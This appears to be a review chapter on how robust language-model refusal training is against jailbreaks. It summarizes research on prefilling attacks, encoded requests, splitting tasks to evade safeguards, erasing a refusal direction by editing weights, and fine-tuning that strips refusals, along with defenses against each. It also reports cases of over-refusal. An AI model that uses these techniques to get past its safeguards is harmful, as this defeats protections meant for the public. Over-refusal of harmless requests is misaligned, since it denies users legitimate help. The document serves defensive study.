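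The second is mismatched generalization. A base model learns from text in a great many languages, formats and encodings, while refusal training uses a far smaller set of prompts, mostly in ordinary language. The model can therefore understand some requests that its refusal training did not cover, and it answers them as it would any other request.

The researchers used these ideas to design attacks and tried them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, then the companies' leading models. At least one attack worked on over 96% of the prompts, and on every prompt in a smaller set that the developers had found in their own red teaming and specifically tried to fix. These figures reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve rather than how often an average attempt succeeds.

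Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix the failures of safety training. Training a larger model on the same objectives leaves the conflict between them in place, and if the refusal data stays the same, the larger model can understand more kinds of input that the data doesn't cover. For example, attacks that encoded the request mostly failed on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not read the encoding, whereas GPT-4 could. They concluded that safety training has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

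The argument is about scaling up a model without changing its refusal training, but developers have changed that training. OpenAI's o1 decodes a disguised request in its chain of thought and can then apply the rule for the plain version. Consistency training addresses the mismatch more directly. The developer takes a harmful request that the model already refuses, disguises it, and trains the model to refuse the disguised version in the same way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, and the jailbreak success rate on one benchmark fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model still has to generalize to disguises that the developer did not include, and consistency training does not remove the competing objectives.

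### Comparing models and attacks

Until 2024, researchers tested their attacks on different requests and judged success in different ways, so it was hard to say which models were robust. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to standardize the comparison. It contains 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of which involve an image, and a trained classifier judges whether each answer carries out the behavior. HarmBench also fixes the allowed answer length, because changing that alone could shift an attack's measured success by up to 30%.

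The researchers ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. None of the attacks worked well on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one of them. Robustness differed greatly between model families, but it was not correlated with model size within any of six families, whose models ranged from 7 billion to about 70 billion parameters.

The HarmBench data fit the conclusion that training matters and model size does not. I think this is mostly right, but the evidence is correlational. Model families differ in their base models, their ordinary fine-tuning data, their refusal data and how much red teaming their developers did, and HarmBench did not vary any of these separately. Comparisons within a family isolate the effect of size better because the developer usually trains each size in a similar way, though nobody outside the company can be sure that the methods match.

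Ganguli and colleagues had the advantage of training every model themselves. Their results conflict with HarmBench's only on the weaker of their two measures, which showed a benefit from size. The attacks also differed, as Ganguli's crowdworkers improvised in conversation while most of HarmBench's methods are automated. Neither study gives much reason to expect that size alone makes a model refuse more reliably.

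### Training against attacks

Mazeika and colleagues also tested training a model on the attacks themselves, using a form of adversarial training called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). The method keeps a pool of harmful requests, each with text that an automated attack has added to get past the model's refusals. At each step, it takes a few requests from the pool and runs the attack to improve the added text against the current model. It then updates the model to resist the improved attacks and returns them to the pool. R2D2 reuses attacks because starting each one from scratch would take far too much computation, but it occasionally restarts some to keep the pool varied.

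Suppose $x$ is an attacked request, $t$ is the opening of a compliant answer that the attack tries to bring about, and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a refusal. The two safety losses are

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p(t \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x).$$

The "away" loss makes the compliant opening less likely. The loss is 2.30 when the model gives that opening a probability of 0.9, and only 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. By then the loss has little further effect, but the model might still comply with different wording. The "toward" loss addresses this by raising the probability of a refusal. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

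R2D2 reduced the success rate of the attack type used in training to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size that Meta had put through extensive refusal training. It gave weaker protection against attacks that worked differently, so the 5.9% is a good measure of how well a model can learn to resist a known attack but a poor guide to how it will handle a new one. The R2D2 model also had lower general ability, scoring 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, against 6.5 for a comparable model.

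OpenAI's recent tests address this weakness. One test in the GPT-6 Astra card uses a fixed set of jailbreaks generated by other models, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to produce training data. A second test uses attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation, all of which OpenAI kept out of training. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors on both. In a separate account of the model's safeguards, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

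That improvement may be overstated, because OpenAI built the fixed jailbreak set to defeat its earlier models, and their low scores partly reflect how it chose the prompts. The next release also regressed somewhat in jailbreak resistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing these regressions.

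### Repeated attempts

Refusal training gives little protection against someone who keeps trying, even if only 1% of attempts to get a harmful answer succeed. Over 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one harmful answer is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. To keep that probability to 1%, a developer would need to reduce the success rate to about 0.01% per attempt.

This result depends on repeated attempts being independent. If a model always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest, its average failure rate is also 1%, but repeating a request never changes the outcome.

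OpenAI accounts for persistent attackers by reporting worst-case results for its conversational attacks. GPT-6 Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. This measure is far stricter than the average refusal rate, and much more useful to a developer when one harmful answer is enough to do serious damage.

### Attacks on whole systems

Users of commercial chat models interact with both the model and its classifiers, so outside testers often attack the whole system. They mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across many harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though they had become harder to find. The largest increase in effort was about 40-fold, between two models released six months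 apart. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one.

A determined person with the right skills could still spend seven hours on an attack. Later testers have found some systems harder to break. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. These attempts covered only cybersecurity tasks, with the safeguards switched on, so they do not contradict the Institute's findings in other areas. A second, automated attacker from the company Gray Swan asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

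These results do not show how much of the protection comes from refusal training. If a model complies with 5% of attacks and its classifiers independently miss 10% of those, 0.5% of attacks get through. The result is the same if a model complies with 50% and its classifiers miss 1%. But if someone found a way around the classifiers, the second model would comply with ten times as many attacks as the first. To measure the model's own refusals separately, testers need a version with the classifiers switched off, which SecureBio had but most outside testers do not.

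Trajectory Labs did make some progress by splitting a task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy permits, without telling Fable 5.1 what the target was. Four of the ten sessions that used this method ended in a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, but each time a second, less capable model had to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own. Its safeguards blocked the requests that stated the real objective. The others were the kind of defensive or educational question that Anthropic wants the model to answer, and a refusal rate would not count those answers as failures.

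## Experiments on the model's internals and weights

Researchers read and alter a model's internal activity and weights to find out what refusal training changed inside it and how easily someone could undo the change. Tests with prompts can't establish either. Most of these experiments need open weights, so they cover open models that are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Models that refuse the same requests can differ in how much probability they give to harmful answers. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models that all refused 100 harmful requests when they wrote their most likely answer. The researchers then added up the probability of harmful alternatives among each model's other likely answers. The total was 0.004 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. In the worst case across a set of known jailbreaks, the order reversed,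 with 0.907 for Qwen and 0.782 for Mistral.

### Shallow refusals

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They called this shallow safety alignment.

Their evidence uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the chat model gives each possible next token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the base model gives it $Q(v)$, the divergence is

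$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities is zero when the models agree, and it grows as the chat model assigns higher probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. Suppose an answer can start only with "I", which leads to a refusal, or with "Sure". If the chat model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.15. If the chat model gives two tokens later in the answer probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the base model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence there is only 0.02.

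Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to 330 requests and measured, at each token, how far the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's, for both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

A second experiment used only the base models, which had received no refusal training. Base Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary writing, people who start by declining rarely go on to help, and a base model has already learned that pattern. Refusal training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings more likely. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began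 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The weakness is easier to see if we split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ into its first token and the rest:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose the base model produces the first token of a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and the rest, given that token, with probability 0.9, so the full answer has probability 0.63. Refusal training that lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, reduces the total to 0.0009, and the model will pass almost any test that uses plain requests. But if the first token gets into the answer anyway, the model still completes the harmful answer with probability 0.9. If training had also lowered the second probability to 0.05, the model would complete it only 5% of the time.

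Several kinds of attack exploit this. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer. Many automated jailbreaks search for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening likely, and unusual sampling settings can produce one by chance. In Qi and colleagues' tests, prefilling raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 50%.

Both usual training methods reward the shortcut. SFT data contains no refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, because people don't write them. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the chat model itself writes. If a harmful first token has a probability of 0.001, only about one sampled answer in a thousand starts with it, so training rarely penalizes what comes next.

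### Training refusals to reach further

Qi and colleagues tested a remedy by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on the missing kind of example, a harmful request followed by the start of a harmful answer that breaks off into a refusal. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep the model useful. The success rate of the strongest prefilling attack fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. For an automated attack that adds optimized text to the prompt, it fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

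The remedy worked best against prefilling, which closely resembles the new examples. It was less effective against longer openings. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful openings hundreds of tokens long. A Gemma 2 9B model trained with the remedy refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark. That is far better than the ordinary version, which refused at most 1.3% of the time, but training had largely moved the weak point further into the answer.

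Newer models had the same weakness. Writing a short harmful opening to the model's answer cut the refusal rate of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, from nearly 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 needed a longer opening, which cut its refusal rate to below 25%. A company that runs its own model can stop customers from writing the start of its answers, but it can't stop people who have downloaded the model.

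### A direction for refusal

KL divergence compares what two models would write. Other experiments examine a model's activations, the long list of numbers it uses to represent the text at each step. The list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers. Suppose a model used only two numbers, which averaged (4, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The direction from harmless to harmful would be an increase in the first number with no change in the second.

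In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction linked to refusal in the activations of each of 13 open chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers erased the direction from a model's activations, the model answered harmful requests it had previously refused. When they added it, models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". These results suggest that the direction helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

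A small permanent edit to the weights had the same effect as erasing the direction while the model ran, and it did little damage to the model's other abilities. On HarmBench requests, the attack success rate for the edited Qwen 7B was 79.2% with its standard system prompt and 74.8% without one. For Llama 2 7B, it was 22.6% with the system prompt, which contains safety instructions, and 79.9% without it. Llama 2 could evidently still refuse when instructed to, so the edit left some of what refusal depends on intact. But the system prompt gives a developer little protection, since anyone able to edit the weights can also leave it out.

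Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of comparing averages. They found cones, meaning sets of directions whose mixtures also control refusal. Some directions were independent in the strict sense that intervening on one left the others undisturbed across the model's layers. Because the search was for directions whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests, each one is another way to disable refusal rather than a backup.

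*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and of requests that lack necessary information. The typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal. Erasing the safety direction largely removed safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests it should decline for other reasons.

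These results correct the claim that refusal is mediated by a single direction, but they don't make refusal look much more robust. They come mostly from models that answer without first writing a chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that the chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Developers can train against this kind of edit. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, uniform refusals make the direction easy to isolate. They fine-tuned three small models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why. Erasing the refusal direction lowered refusal rates in these models by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in the originals. The edit also made the defended models less coherent, which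 suggests that refusal had become harder to separate from their other abilities. Even without an attack, the defended models scored about one point lower on a general-knowledge test. The experiment removed only one direction at a time, so it did not test what happens when an attacker removes a larger part of a cone.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combined this idea with Qi and colleagues' remedy. During training they randomly suppressed the refusal direction and inserted harmful openings into the model's responses, so it had to learn to refuse anyway. Attack success fell by about 95% across four families of open models and six attacks. They did not study attacks that fine-tune the model.

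### Recognizing harm without refusing

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could represent the harm, the refusal or a mixture. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Moving a model's activations along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Moving them along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without reversing its assessment of whether the request was harmful. A model can also represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, which may account for some over-refusal. According to the summary of this work in *Minionese* (2026), a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

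How clearly a model's activations separate harmful from harmless conversations seems to depend on when they are read. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the answer begins, and proposes fine-tuning that ties the two together. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the answer. The difference became clearer as the answer grew, provided they inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. A simple classifier trained on those activations was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, including models whose visible refusals had collapsed.

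The signal is more useful for detecting harm than for controlling the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used it on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to flag every harmful prompt under attack, with no false alarms. Adding the harm direction to the activations restored refusals in 71% to 83% of harmful cases at best, but it also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless prompts. A developer could use the detector in a classifier safeguard, as Bai and colleagues tried with a simpler screen in 2022.

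### Refusals after further training

Many companies fine-tune a chat model for their own purposes, which may remove its refusals. A 2023 study led by Xiangyu Qi found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo refusal training, and that even harmless data could weaken it. Qi and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2024. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 1.5% and Gemma 7B answered 1.8%.

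| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Math problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Fine-tuning on harmful examples undid the refusals of both models, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Harmless data had much less consistent effects. Training on summaries raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% but hardly affected Gemma. A harmless dataset that is safe for one model may weaken another's refusals, so a company needs to test refusals again after fine-tuning.

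The constrained columns show a defense that follows from the shallow account. If refusals depend on the first few tokens, fine-tuning should leave those tokens mostly alone. Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's effect on training by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original chat model's probability for the token, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability in the model being fine-tuned, and a larger $\beta_t$ means a tighter constraint. Both probabilities take the preceding text into account. The weight starts at 1. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as it was, the weight is 0.02 for the second to fifth tokens, where $\beta_t$ is 2. For later tokens, where $\beta_t$ is 0.1, it is still 0.89.

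The constraint limited Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to 3.2% after summarization training. The model's summarization score was 50.1, compared with 51.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was larger for math, where accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose this constraint because it runs the training. With open weights, whoever downloads the model decides how to train it, but the developer can still make accidental damage to refusals less likely. The model that Qi and colleagues trained on interrupted harmful answers kept its refusals better through harmless fine-tuning, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

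Someone with the weights may not need to train the model to weaken its refusals. Arditi and colleagues' edit used no harmful answers and was of rank one, the simplest kind of low-rank change to a weight matrix. Wollschläger and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Boyi Wei and others in which removing safety-critical neurons made models less robust. Refusal training on an open model therefore protects much less against people willing to modify the model than against those who use it as released.

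### Does newer training go deeper?

The training method affects how a model refuses internally. In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned three open base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on matched data, using three methods. In all three models, training on written reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods. The methods also left models vulnerable to different kinds of jailbreak, though the experiment doesn't show that the internal differences caused this.

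Deliberative alignment has a model reason about the rules before it answers, which might make its refusals less shallow. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* tested small models trained on the reasoning of other models. Many prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer drew safe ones in more than half of eight new attempts. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the base model would have written. Attack success fell by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks when the answer chosen was the one whose internal representation least resembled the base model's, though general knowledge also declined somewhat. This supports Bai and colleagues' worry that training leaves harmful tendencies in place beneath the refusals. However, the result may not carry over to OpenAI's own models, because the models tested were small and learned from other models' reasoning.

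The order of the training data also matters. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They trained in stages from easy pairs to hard ones, starting each stage from the model produced by the previous one. Across three open models, the average rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts was 9.9%, compared with 23.5% for standard DPO, and the attack success rate was 20.9%, compared with 37.4%.

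Staged training also affected later tokens in the answer more than standard DPO did. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in a set of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. For Qwen3 8B, the success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. Shallowness therefore depends partly on how developers train models, and they can reduce it while still using preference data.

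R2D2, the adversarial training method from HarmBench, gave less encouraging results. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one 7-billion-parameter model through this training. They used a fixed set of attacks and another set newly generated against each version of the model.

| Training step | Success of fixed attacks | Success of fresh attacks | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
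|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

At step 50 the model looked perfectly secure because it refused everything, and it gave no useful answers to 60 harmless requests. As it became more useful, it also became easier to attack, by much more than the fixed attacks showed. The direction that best controlled refusal moved from a late layer to an early one, but control still depended on only a few dimensions. When the researchers intervened on those dimensions at step 500, the fixed attacks stopped working, but the model went back to refusing 96.8% of the safe prompts.
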